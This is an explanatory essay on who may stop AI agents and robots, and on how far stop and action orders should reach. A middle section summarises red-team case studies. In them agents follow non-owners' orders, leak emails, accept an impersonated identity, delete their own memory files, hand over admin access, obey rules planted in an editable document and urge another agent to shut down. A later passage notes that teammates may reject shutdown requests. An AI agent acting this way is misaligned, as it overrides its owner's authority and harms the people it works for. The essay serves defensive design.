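OpenClaw's list suits one person talking to one agent. In a chat with twelve agents, adding an agent's name to a stop order can prevent it from matching an exact-match list. "Stop, tester" is clearer than "Stop", but it doesn't match, so it would go to the model and wait in the queue like any other message.

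"Stop openclaw" names the product, so if all twelve agents ran OpenClaw, every one of them would treat it as a stop order. A command tagged with an agent's username is more precise. In OpenClaw's tests, "/stop@openclaw_bot" counts as a stop order when the agent's own username is "openclaw_bot".

In a fleet, each agent's list could include its own name and any groups it belongs to, so that robot 7 recognises "robot 7 stop" and "stop aisle 3" as quickly as "stop". The other robots need the same entries so that robot 4, for example, can recognise "robot 7 stop" as an order for robot 7 and carry on. Software that recognised only the word "stop" would halt robot 4 as well. In speech, the supervisor might say "Stop!" before the name, as the controller did at LaGuardia. A moving robot would then have to halt on the first word and resume if the name was another robot's.

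Mention gating would block a bare "Stop" before the software compared it with the list, so the phrase check has to come before the mention check or be exempt from it.

### Who may stop OpenClaw and Claude Tag

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), published on March 2, describes a moderate-severity security flaw that let people with no authority over an OpenClaw agent disrupt its work by stopping it. Versions up to 2026.2.26 checked whether a message was a stop phrase but not whether its sender was allowed to command the agent. The same flaw let outsiders use a command that lists information about the agent's models and how it logs in to them. Version 2026.3.1 checks the sender in both cases.

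A second flaw shows that the check must also use the sender's identity. When OpenClaw checked a command against the owner's list of approved people, it could accept a conversation's identity instead of the sender's, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026). If an owner had listed a group chat's identity, anyone writing in that group might have passed as an approved sender.

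OpenClaw now silently ignores command-only messages from unauthorised senders. This gives an attacker no information, but a colleague who types "/stop" isn't told that someone else will have to stop the agent.

Claude Tag lets any member of a Slack channel type "/remove @Claude" to stop Claude from reading or posting there, unless the workspace's Slack administrator has restricted the command, according to Anthropic. Removal is less targeted than a stop order, and it isn't clear whether it also ends a task that Claude has already started.

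Each default suits the people who can reach that agent. Strangers may be able to message an OpenClaw agent through its owner's WhatsApp or Telegram account. Members of a Slack channel are mostly colleagues using their own names, so anyone who repeatedly removed Claude as a prank would soon have to explain it to a manager.

Other systems fall between the two. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* describes an agent called Hermes. Its operators can divide people into administrators, who may use every command, and regular users, who may use only those on a list. Regular users always keep "/help" and "/whoami", which shows them their own identity. An operator who wants everyone to be able to stop the agent could add a stop command to the list.

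### Should anyone be able to stop an agent?

The person who notices a danger often isn't the one in charge. When a visitor shouts "Robot 5, stop that!", the visitor may have seen a child behind the robot. Finding the supervisor would take too long, and the robot might also take too long to recognise the visitor's voice in a noisy warehouse. Emergency-stop buttons can be pressed by anyone close enough for the same reason. Yue's agent belonged to her alone, but if she had been on a flight, a colleague who saw the emails disappearing could have helped only if the agent accepted stop orders from other people.

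The same threshold applies to g, the probability that a stop order from an unauthorised person points to a real danger. In the warehouse example, ignoring a real danger is 500 times as bad as halting needlessly, so robot 5 should halt even if only one such order in 500 is serious.

But saboteurs react to the rule. If one message can end a run, a competitor can write a script that sends "stop" every minute, and g falls as the false orders accumulate. F also rises, because the agent loses its whole day's work instead of a few seconds. For some agents, F is high from the start. An agent that watches a company's network for intruders, for example, is an obvious target, because an intruder would begin by telling it to stop.

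How well this reply works depends on the channel. Somebody who shouts at a robot has to be in the building, where other people can see them and a guard will eventually arrive if they keep doing it, whereas somebody who sends messages over the internet can be anywhere and can automate them. It therefore seems reasonable for a robot to halt when anyone within earshot tells it to, and for a software agent to check who sent a stop order. A robot that also takes commands over a network should halt for anyone within earshot but check who sent any stop order that arrives over the network.

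Checking authority doesn't prevent every needless stop, because authorised people make mistakes too. During the study by Shapira and colleagues, an owner saw agents replying to each other, thought they were in an endless loop, panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### What non-owners persuaded agents to do

Shapira and colleagues' case studies show how stop orders can be used for sabotage, and that agents may obey action orders from the wrong people. The researchers were looking for failures, so their results show what can happen but not how often. The models date from early 2026.

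Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, did most of what a researcher who didn't own them asked, including running commands, listing files and transferring data. A third agent, Ash, gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. The agents mainly refused requests that looked suspicious. They seem to have given more weight to whether a request looked harmless than to whether the sender had authority, although an authority check would have been useful for action orders that looked harmless.

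In another case, a researcher talked Ash into taking itself out of service. Ash had named the researcher in a public post without permission, and the researcher rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash then refused to respond to other, uninvolved users. More than an hour after it first agreed to leave, its owner told Ash that the server was Ash's own, and it agreed to stay. Checking who sent a stop phrase would not have helped, because nobody used one and the model itself gave the researcher a power that belonged to the owner.

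Impersonation also worked, but not in every channel. A researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's and made privileged requests. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the display name as proof of identity. It began preparing to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. Software that checked the account's permanent ID against the owner's in every channel would have blocked this attack.

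A model may also take orders from text that nobody sent it as a message. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit, and later added a "holiday" on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down. Checking only incoming messages against a phrase list won't detect a "stop" in a document or on a web page. But if a model may act on stop orders wherever it reads them, anyone who can edit a page it visits can try to stop it.

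The agents did resist some attacks. A researcher asked one of them to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for every agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised them as malicious and refused to pass them on. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image. These attempts tested whether an agent would send a malicious broadcast, not whether others would obey one. An agent that received a fake "everybody stop" would have less evidence to judge it by, since a genuine one might look much the same.

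### Separating a pause from a shutdown

Much of the disagreement about who may stop an agent comes from treating every stop order alike. A pause, the end of a run and a permanent shutdown all count as stop orders, but they differ in how much a saboteur could do with them. A designer could require more authority as the damage becomes harder to undo:

| Order | Who could give it | Harm if the order is malicious |
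|---|---|---|
| Pause | Anyone nearby, or any member of a closed channel | Lost time |
| End the run | Approved senders | Lost work |
| Shut down and delete files, or change who is in charge | The owner, after an identity check | Possibly permanent loss |

Pausing robot 5 for one minute in every ten would take up a tenth of its working time. But one message that ended an eight-hour run in its last hour could waste seven hours of work, and the attack on Ash's files destroyed its stored memory. This arrangement keeps the proposal's low threshold for a pause. For the other two orders, it uses the rival approach of weighing harm, because the harm of obeying matters more than whether the order starts or stops something.

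A pause needs rules about how it ends. A software agent could resume automatically after a few minutes if no approved person confirmed the order, which would limit what a saboteur could do from a distance. A robot that resumed on a timer might drive into the person who had stopped it, so it should wait for somebody with authority to clear it, although this leaves it more exposed to pranks. To reduce pranks, the robot could ignore anyone who has already halted it several times, but that person may be the only one who can see that its brakes are failing.

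## How far a stop order should reach

A pause does less damage than a shutdown, but it can still halt too many agents or too few. If a supervisor shouts "Stop!" because robot 7 is about to run over someone's foot, the order could apply to robot 7, to every robot in the aisle, or to the whole floor. Machine builders face the same choice with emergency-stop buttons and have to make it in advance.

### What an emergency-stop button covers

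The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), defines a stop device's "span of control" as the section of machinery, chosen in advance, that the device controls. This is normally the whole machine, but a designer can make an exception where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Each span can then cover part of a machine, all of it or a group of machines, and spans can overlap.

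Control Engineering's *Integrated and distributed safety for motion control* describes a bottling line whose filler, capper, labeller and packaging machine work in separate cells. If a safety system suddenly slows the labeller, bottles can back up behind it. If a stop button halted only the labeller, the filler might keep sending bottles towards the worker who pressed it. Stopping the whole line would avoid that, but every small jam would then idle all four machines.

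ISO requires designers to take five things into account when they assign spans. The standard concerns buttons, but the same considerations carry over fairly well to a shout:

| What the designer considers | What it could mean for a shouted "Stop!" |
|---|---|
| The layout and how much of it is visible | Robots the supervisor can see are likelier targets than robots behind a rack |
| Whether people can recognise the hazard, for example by sight, noise or smell | A hidden robot is still a candidate if it is grinding against a shelf |
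| Safety implications for the production process | A robot unloading an oven may have to finish |
| Foreseeable exposure to hazards | Robots in aisles where people walk matter most |
| Adjacent hazards | Robot 8, following close behind robot 7, could run into it |

Where different buttons stop different machines, people must be able to tell at each button what it will stop, preferably from a pictogram or the button's position. They shouldn't need to read instructions or already know the system. A shouted order can't be labelled, but an operator can still decide in advance which robots it covers. "Every robot in this hall" would work well because anyone can see where a hall ends, whereas "every robot within 18 metres" would be hard to judge in an emergency.

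ISO also requires the button to be designed so that nobody has to think about the effects before pressing it. A visitor who sees a hand caught in the labeller should press it without wondering about the filler, because the designer has already done so. Industrial practice therefore combines the proposal with its rival, which weighs harms. The rule at the moment of danger is as simple as the proposal's, and the designer weighs the harms months earlier, when choosing the span and how the machine stops.

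A category 0 stop cuts the power to a machine's motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then cuts it. The choice between them depends on a risk assessment. A heavy machine may coast further without power than it would with its motors braking, so cutting the power at once isn't always safer. Cutting it eventually still matters because, as Control Engineering explains, power continues to reach the motor after a software stop, so an error could set the machine moving again.

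After someone presses the button, no start command may affect the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the button, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

The standard and its British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), exempt hand-held and hand-operated machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A cooling pump could be exempt if its main danger is that it might stop. When a machine does need an emergency stop, the stop must not create new hazards or interfere with functions such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people. Brakes, or magnets that hold a workpiece in place, may therefore have to stay on.

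### One robot, one zone or the whole site

Fleets of mobile robots have stops of all three sizes. Omron puts two emergency-stop buttons on each side of its HD-1500 robot. Pressing any of them brings that robot to a controlled stop and then disconnects its motors, which amounts to a category 1 stop. A person has to be within arm's reach of the robot to press one, but there is no doubt about which robot will stop.

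Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* describes an alarm that stops all the warehouse robots in a zone. When a user activates it, each robot finishes what it is handling, stops and releases its drive brakes so that people can push it out of the way. A robot also does this by itself after several minutes without a network connection.

This feature suits an evacuation, where the danger comes from something other than the robots and a few more seconds of work do no harm. Despite its name, it isn't connected to the building's fire alarm. The user has to press a button and then confirm on a second screen. It wouldn't make a good emergency stop in ISO's sense, because ISO requires a single action and because a worker whose fingers are in a robot's way can't wait for the robot to finish handling a box.

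An operator using fleet software from MiR, a Danish robot maker, can order an evacuation of one zone or all of them, and the robots then drive to the nearest evacuation positions (MiR, 2019). The site needs at least one position per robot. The order also ends all the robots' missions, so after the all-clear they wait where they are for new ones. A newer module starts the evacuation when it receives a fire-alarm signal and lets robots recover interrupted missions, according to MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations*.

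An evacuation order tells robots to stop working and go somewhere, so it is partly a stop order and partly an action order. Neither company's approach is safer everywhere, because a parked robot can block an escape route and a moving one can get in the way of people running along it. Releasing the brakes works well if one person can push the robot, but poorly if it is carrying a tonne of goods.

The stops with the widest reach use radio. Hoist Magazine reports that Conductix-Wampfler's Jay RadioSafe system can stop an unlimited number of mobile robots across a site, using a signal that a dedicated transmitter sends continuously. The usual reason for sending a signal continuously is to make robots stop when they lose it. If Jay RadioSafe works this way, a robot that drives out of range stops instead of missing the order, but a broken transmitter would also stop every robot on the site.

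Conductix-Wampfler advertises a quick restart of the entire fleet after a stop. Magazino's robots enter an error state that somebody has to clear on each one separately. This is slower, but it gives a person a reason to check each robot before it moves, whereas a site-wide restart could start a robot that a technician is kneeling beside.

### Pausing, cancelling and shutting down

Reach covers tasks as well as robots. Through VDA 5050, the German interface for robot fleets, the central fleet control can send a robot orders of increasing severity:

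| Order | What the robot does | How it gets back to work |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops driving and pauses any other activity that allows it | A resume order continues the same task |
| Cancel | Stops as soon as possible and drops the task | It needs a new task |
| Hibernate | Stops, clears its task and ignores everything except a wake-up order | A wake-up order or a preset time |
| Shut down | Disconnects from the network, but only if it is already idle | Somebody has to restart it by other means |

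A pause is the mildest stop order and can also be the fastest. A paused robot doesn't have to reach the next point on its route before stopping, whereas a robot that follows fixed lines may drive on to the next point when fleet control cancels its task. Shutdown doesn't work on a moving robot. A pause is therefore the best order when a supervisor needs to keep a robot from hitting someone.

Fleet control can put a task number in the cancel order. If robot 7 has already finished that task and begun another, the order fails with a warning and the robot continues the new task. Limiting the order to one task helps when a customer has cancelled a single delivery, but it would be a mistake in an emergency, when the robot has to stop whatever it is doing.

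VDA also lets a resume order restart a robot that somebody paused with a button on the robot, if the operator has configured it that way. This could endanger a worker who pauses robot 7 to step in front of it, because fleet control might then resume every paused robot in the hall. ISO's rule for emergency stops, under which start commands have no effect until a person resets the device, would prevent this.

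Robots need permission from fleet control to enter some areas. VDA lets designers specify whether a robot that loses permission while inside should stop, carry on or leave. The default here too is to stop and report an error, but designers can make exceptions for places where a stationary robot would be in the way.

### Stopping a swarm in the air

Drones can't all simply stop. Crazyswarm is a research platform for flying many small quadcopters together, with a reported successful flight of 49 drones using three radios. Crazyswarm2 has replaced it for new projects, but the older version shows how a group order differs from an emergency order.

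Each drone can belong to up to eight groups, according to Crazyswarm's *Python API Reference*. The software records membership as eight binary digits, one per group. A drone in groups 1 and 3 has the number 00000101, reading from the right. A broadcast order carries a number of the same kind, and the drone obeys if both numbers have a 1 in the same position:

| Order's number | Meaning | Does the drone in groups 1 and 3 obey? |
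|---|---|---|
| 00000100 | Group 3 | Yes |
| 00000010 | Group 2 | No |
| 00000000 | Every drone | Yes |

An operator can land group 2 with one radio packet while the other drones keep flying. The group defaults to zero, so a broadcast landing or take-off order that names no group applies to every drone. As with MAVLink's empty address, this default is sensible for landing but risky for take-off.

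The emergency order cannot be limited to a group of drones. It cuts the motors of all of them, and they ignore every later command until somebody resets them physically or sends a reboot command. A drone hovering two metres up would hit the floor about 0.6 seconds later, at roughly six metres per second.

Crazyswarm's emergency order, which cuts the drones' motors, is for when the operator realises that the control program is faulty. Its gentler orders wouldn't help then. An ordinary "stop" also cuts the motors, but the next command restarts them, so a faulty program could send the drones straight back up. "Land" depends on the drones following a controlled descent. Dropping the drones is acceptable because each weighs about as much as a letter and researchers usually fly them in a laboratory. The same order to heavy drones above a crowd could kill people.

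Other swarms land in an emergency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system in which the operator has a separate radio channel for ordering all the aircraft to land immediately and switch off their motors. A failure of the ordinary channel does not disable this one. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes a platform on which operators can command one drone or all of them, and a safety program monitors each drone separately. If a drone leaves the permitted area or its position estimate becomes too uncertain, the program lands that drone.

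Software can also make it harder to address a whole swarm by accident. The drone-control software Skybrush normally sends commands only to the drones an operator has selected. Skybrush's *Broadcast mode* describes a button that makes commands go to every drone for five seconds, after which they go only to the selected drones again.

Requiring an extra button press to command every drone protects against an accidental mass take-off, but an operator who needs to halt them all has to press it too. Under the proposal, the designer would add a permanently available "land all" button that skips the extra step, while any order to take off or move would still require it.

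### Agents that have started other agents

A software agent can leave work running elsewhere when it stops. Suppose Priya asks her OpenClaw agent why the test server is slow, and it starts three sub-agents to read the logs, run a load test and draft a report. If she stops only the parent agent, the load test could keep slowing the server down.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes stop commands that differ in how far they reach. Each job an agent works on is a "run" with its own identifier.

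| Command | What it stops |
|---|---|
| "/stop" in the chat | All the session's work, everything in its queue and all active descendants |
| An abort that names a run | That run and its descendants, leaving unrelated work and queues alone |
| A session-wide abort | The session's work and its descendants, and the queue only if the sender asks for that |
| A plain chat abort with no run named | The chat's current work, but none of the sub-agents |

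"/stop" is the right choice for someone who is alarmed and doesn't know which part of the work is going wrong. The abort that names a run suits a program or developer that can identify the faulty run. The plain chat abort is the most likely to surprise people, because it leaves the sub-agents running even though omitting the run's name seems to widen its reach.

By default, each agent may have five active children, and agents may start others down to five levels. In principle, one agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. Only eight sub-agents run at a time unless somebody raises the limit, so a stop order also has to reach those still waiting. When OpenClaw successfully cancels a run, the queued members of its swarm feature don't start.

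Killing the program may stop sub-agents only temporarily. After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes any that the shutdown interrupted, unless they have been inactive too long or keep failing. This is useful after a power cut, but if someone shuts down a misbehaving agent this way, as Summer Yue more or less did with the one deleting her email, its sub-agents could resume after the computer is started again. An explicit stop command is safer than a restart if the person can still send one.

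Claude Code's teams are shallower, since teammates can't start their own teammates. The user can stop a teammate by selecting it in the panel and pressing "x", or can ask the lead in ordinary words to shut it down. According to Anthropic, the lead then sends a shutdown request, and the teammate may accept the request or reject it with an explanation. A teammate that accepts finishes its current request or tool call before shutting down, which can take time.

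Letting an agent refuse a shutdown request makes sense when the request comes from another agent, because the lead might wrongly decide that the job is done while a teammate is halfway through moving a database. It makes much less sense when a person wants the agent stopped. If Priya types "Ask the tester to shut down" because she has seen it deleting files, she has given a stop order, but the tester receives a request from the lead that it can refuse. Pressing "x" avoids this problem. The software could also mark requests that began with a person and remove the option to refuse them.

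This kind of stop also differs from an industrial emergency stop, which stays in force until a person resets it. If the lead messages a teammate that is no longer running, Claude Code can bring the teammate back with its conversation and give it the message as its next task. A lead that didn't know why the user had stopped the tester might restart it this way. A user's stop could instead stay in force until a person lifts it.

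### What it costs when a whole fleet halts

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The figures come from the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, which described a hearing on the incident in March 2026. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

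Waymo's cars stopped in the road during a San Francisco power outage, though nobody had ordered them to. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and they waited in the road for answers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of some cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile-phone networks.

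The case therefore shows how much harm a mass halt can do, whatever causes it. The harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because other drivers can go round one car but may have no way round hundreds. In the threshold formula, the harm from a needless halt depends on how many other cars are halting too, so a rule that is right for each car separately can be wrong for the fleet. In an earthquake, cars that halted this way could block far more than one ambulance.

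Waymo eventually gave its fleet a better stop order. It paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park at the kerb, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

An outsider can also halt a fleet by sending a stop order. On August 25, 2023, somebody stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin in north-west Poland by imitating the railway's emergency signal. The signal, called "radio-stop", consists of three tones on a known frequency, and a train that receives it brakes automatically. Wired reported in *The Cheap Radio Hack That Disrupted Poland's Railway System* (2023) that the signal had no encryption and no check on who sent it. Services resumed within hours, and the rail operator said passengers had not been in danger.

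It makes sense for the signal to reach every train in range, because a driver who sees a blocked line has no time to find out which trains are approaching it. Checking who sent the signal would have prevented the hoax, but a train with faulty or outdated equipment could then fail to respond to a genuine warning. The wide reach was tolerable in Poland partly because a train can usually stand on the track without much danger.

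Needless stops can also lead people to disable safety systems. In Control Engineering, a safety manager at the automation company Beckhoff says that operators are tempted to override a machine's safety system when they can't find out why the machine won't run. Similarly, if every shout halts the whole warehouse, someone may eventually turn off the microphones.

### When a stop signal names nobody

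Some stop signals apply to people based on where they are. Suppose highway patrol cars drive slowly side by side to hold back traffic before a crash site, and a robotaxi comes up behind them.

The police are ordering every vehicle behind the patrol cars to stop, without naming any. A car would miss that order if it waited for a personal instruction or treated the patrol cars as ordinary obstacles to drive round. The order doesn't apply to a car that has already passed them, which would be right to keep going, since stopping would leave it on the stretch of road that the police are trying to keep clear.

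Military pilots use different words for stop orders that reach different groups. In the US armed forces' list of brevity codes, which are short radio terms with fixed meanings, "knock it off" means that everyone in a training exercise must cease their manoeuvres and attacks. "Terminate" ends a local engagement without affecting the rest of the exercise. If four fighters are practising in two pairs and one pair has finished, a call of "terminate" lets the other pair continue. If an outside aircraft enters the area, somebody calls "knock it off".

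A fighter can't stop in midair, so both calls end the mock fight and leave the pilots to keep flying, safely clear of each other.

Two agreed phrases would also help in a warehouse. "Stop!" could halt the robots in the same aisle, and "Everybody stop!" could halt every robot on the floor. The robots would still need a rule for orders whose reach is unclear, because visitors don't train with agreed phrases as pilots do, and even a trained supervisor may shout the wrong one.

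### Hold first, then decide by name

A fleet can separate the urgent part of a stop order from the part that needs precision. When the supervisor shouts "Stop!", it is urgent that the right robot stops moving, but nobody needs to decide in that second which robots should stay stopped. A graded procedure could work like this:

1. **Hold.** Every robot that may be meant stops moving but keeps its power, its load and its task. It accepts no new work.
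2. **Look.** The supervisor finds out what is wrong while everything nearby is still.
3. **Release or shut down by name.** The supervisor might say "Robot 7, shut down. Everyone else in aisle 3, carry on."

Under the proposal, a robot that is unsure whether a hold order addresses it holds anyway. A release is an order to act, so a robot ignores it unless it is clearly addressed. If the supervisor only says "OK, go ahead", the robots stay where they are until they hear a clearer order. A robot that hears its name with "shut down" shuts down and then needs a manual reset.

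Suppose twelve robots hold for 20 seconds before the supervisor releases them. The fleet loses 12 × 20 = 240 seconds, or four robot-minutes. If the shout shut them all down instead, and one person took two minutes to restart each robot in turn, the first would lose two minutes and the last 24. The total would be:

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 156 robot-minutes

A needless hold causes about a fortieth of the loss that a needless shutdown would, so robots can treat a hold order as addressed to them on weaker evidence.

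Even a 20-second hold would lose 200 robot-minutes of work in a fleet of 600, so a shouted stop should still apply only to robots in the hall where it is shouted. If the supervisor adds a name, as in "Stop! Robot 7!", the other robots can resume, except for any whose route passes close to robot 7.

Software agents can use the same procedure. A held agent would finish its current step, start no new one and keep its progress. OpenClaw's stop commands all cancel work, so a hold would need a separate command. The hold would have to apply by default to all the agent's descendants, including those in the queue, because Priya may not know which sub-agent is causing the trouble. She could then cancel the load test by name and release the other two with their work intact.

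The procedure depends on somebody being available to release the agents, which was the weak point in San Francisco. If 30 people each took a minute to release a car, 1,500 cars would need 50 minutes. Releasing a whole group at once is quicker, provided one person can see that the entire group is safe. A hold also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. A robotaxi could clear the road by parking at the nearest safe kerb after a minute, as Waymo later ordered its cars to do, and staying there until released.

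### When even a hold is unsafe

Standing still for 20 seconds can itself cause harm in some situations:

| Situation | What a hold could do | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi is on a level crossing | Leave it in front of a train | Clear the crossing, then hold |
| A robot is in a closing fire door | Keep the door from closing | Clear the doorway, then hold |
| A drone's battery is almost empty | Make it hover until it falls | Land |
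| A robot is pressing somebody against a wall | Keep the person pinned | Release the pressure |
| A humanoid robot is in mid-stride | Make it fall | Finish the step |
| An agent has locked a database while changing it | Block every other program that needs the data | Finish or undo the change, then hold |

In each case, the agent's state makes stopping dangerous, so the agent may have information that the person shouting lacks. Designers can list these states in advance. ISO leaves room for such exceptions, since the emergency-stop function may include movements such as reversing where they reduce the risk of harm.

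The list of exceptions to a stop order should be short, and each exception should have a limit, because a robot that could decide for itself that stopping was unsafe would have an excuse to finish its delivery. For example, a robot in a fire doorway might be allowed to move two metres at walking pace, away from anyone its sensors detect, but then have to stop even if its route continues.

If the only way out of the doorway is towards the person who shouted, the robot should stay put, because moving could cause an injury that nobody can undo. A blocked fire door is also serious, but somebody can push the robot clear if its brakes release. A drone with an empty battery above a crowd has no option that safe, so its operator has to prevent that situation before take-off.

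## Giving an action order to the right agent, once

Twelve robots can all obey "Stop!" without duplicating work, but an order to take a parcel to bay 4 needs only one robot. Under the proposal, a robot that is unsure whether such an order is meant for it ignores the order. This prevents eleven wasted trips, but if all twelve robots are unsure, none of them delivers the parcel.

Suppose the supervisor says "Somebody take that to bay 4", which is an any-one order. If each robot waits for something to single it out, none of them goes. If each robot volunteers, all twelve go. Volunteering at random helps less than it might seem. If each robot goes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one goes is 12q(1 − q)¹¹. The best value of q is 1/12, which gives:

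12 × 1/12 × (11/12)¹¹ ≈ 0.38

In 35 percent of cases no robot goes, and in 26 percent several do. To do better, the robots have to exchange messages or follow a rule that treats them differently, such as "the free robot with the lowest number goes". That rule fails if robot 2 doesn't know that robot 1 is busy.

People in groups also fail to act. Psychologists call this the bystander effect and often explain it by diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness leaves the problem to the others. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) describes limits to that explanation. After some incidents, witnesses reported that they hadn't expected anyone else to help. The effect also occurs when people are merely free to take a coupon from a limited supply. Robots that follow a threshold can likewise all stay put without expecting another robot to act. Each does so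 because its own chance of being the addressee is below the threshold, and no robot is assigned to notice that all twelve have done the same.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines diffusion of responsibility precisely. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, and both do. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. A way of making decisions is "diffusion-free" if it can never leave two agents responsible at once. Similarly, if twelve robots ignore a parcel that any of them could have handled, all twelve are responsible. The remedy is a procedure that makes one robot answerable for the parcel.

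### One agent, a group, any one or all

"Robot 7, take that to bay 4" requires no such procedure as long as robot 7 can go. If its battery is too low, it should refuse openly, and the others should stay where they are, since the supervisor may have had a reason for choosing robot 7. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a scheme for sharing out work in which an agent that receives a task by name either accepts it or refuses and gives the reason. The protocol distinguishes "I can't do this" from "I didn't receive your message correctly", because only the garbled message is worth resending.

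Group orders come in two forms. "Everyone in aisle 3, go and charge" gives each robot in the aisle its own job. "Aisle 3, unload that truck" gives them one job to divide, so moving each crate becomes an any-one order within the group. The wording doesn't always show which form the speaker has in mind. If the supervisor points at two crates and says "You two, take those to bay 4", the robots could take one each or carry both together.

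An order to everybody leaves an agent little doubt that it is included. After "Everybody back to the dock", each robot can set off without finding out who else is going. The robots may still jam the gate, but they can solve that by agreeing to take turns leaving.

Any-one orders, and group jobs that break down into them, are therefore the difficult case. A fleet can choose one agent by having a coordinator assign the work, or by letting agents bid for it or claim it.

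### A coordinator assigns the work

A coordinator receives every order and passes each one to a single agent, as the fleet control does under VDA 5050 and the selector does in AutoGen. *A Research Platform for Multi-Robot Dialogue with Humans* (Marge, Nogar and colleagues, 2019) describes a demonstration of a spoken version with a simulated ground robot and an aerial robot. People gave instructions to search, navigate or follow, and the system turned each one into a task for the appropriate robot.

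A single coordinator keeps two agents from picking up the same job by accident, if it describes the jobs clearly. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* quotes Anthropic as saying that agents "duplicate work, leave gaps" when the lead agent's task descriptions lack detail. If the coordinator tells one agent to find out why the test server is slow and another to check the server's performance, both may run the same load test.

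Coordinators also make mistakes. Anthropic warns that the lead of a Claude Code team sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or decides that the team has finished when tasks remain. If the coordinator breaks down, no agent gets new work, however many are free.

### Agents bid for the work

In Smith's contract net, any agent can hand out a task. It becomes the task's manager, and the agent that does the work becomes the contractor. With the parcel, the steps would be:

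1. **Announcement.** The manager sends every robot a short description of the task, the requirements a bidder must meet (it can lift 10 kilograms, say), the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
2. **Ranking.** Each robot checks whether it meets the requirements. If it does, it ranks the task against any others on offer.
3. **Bid.** An idle robot that wants the task replies with the information the manager asked for, such as its distance from the parcel.
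4. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and gives the task to one robot. It doesn't have to wait for the deadline if a good enough bid arrives early.
5. **Report.** The contractor does the job and reports the result. Until then, the manager can cancel the contract.

Smith tested the protocol in a simulated network of sensors that mapped road traffic. In one exchange, a processing computer announced that it needed sensors in its area. A sensor station offered three, and the computer gave it a contract for two of them. Each station also chose which computer to work for, by waiting until just before the deadline and then bidding to the nearest one it had heard from. Bidding lets each side use its own information. For example, robot 7 can take its full tray into account when deciding whether to bid, even if the coordinator has no record that the tray is full.

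If nobody bids, the manager can't tell why. Smith's solution was to let it demand an immediate reply:

| Reply | Meaning | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | The agent could do the task but is working | Wait, then announce the task again |
| Ineligible | The agent doesn't meet the requirements | Loosen the requirements |
| Low ranking | The agent has ranked other tasks higher | Wait for those tasks to finish, then announce again |

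An agent can also win more tasks than it can do at once. In Smith's version, bids are binding and an agent may have several outstanding, so robot 7 could win three parcels and leave two waiting while other robots stand idle. Letting agents refuse awards would fix this but add at least one message to every transaction. Making each agent wait for the result of one bid before submitting another would leave agents idle.

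If a contractor fails, its manager can notice and announce the task again. This is a strength of the protocol, but it can also put two agents on the same task. A robot that has only lost its radio connection may still be carrying a parcel to bay 4 when the manager sends a second robot to look for the parcel.

In Smith's network, each task started with one computer, which became its manager. But when a supervisor speaks to twelve robots, each could announce the task, and twelve auctions for one parcel could produce twelve winners. The fleet therefore has to choose the manager in advance, for example by having a single speech system announce every spoken order.

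### Agents claim the work

Agents can also claim tasks from a shared list, as Claude Code's teammates do. The lead creates the tasks, and each is marked pending, in progress or completed. According to Anthropic, a teammate that finishes a task picks up the next one that has no owner and isn't blocked by another task.

Without a lock, two teammates could read the list at the same moment, see the same pending task and both start it. Claude Code prevents this with a file lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The second agent has to wait, and by the time it can claim the task, the task already has an owner. If Priya's request to restart the test server is on the list once, only one agent restarts the server.

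The lock can be simple. UT Austin course slides recommend any "atomic" claim, meaning one that either succeeds completely or fails. They use the command for creating a folder, which fails if a folder of that name already exists, so only one agent can succeed.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes 16 agents that worked this way without a coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared code repository. If two agents tried to claim the same one, the repository's software forced the second to choose another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run.

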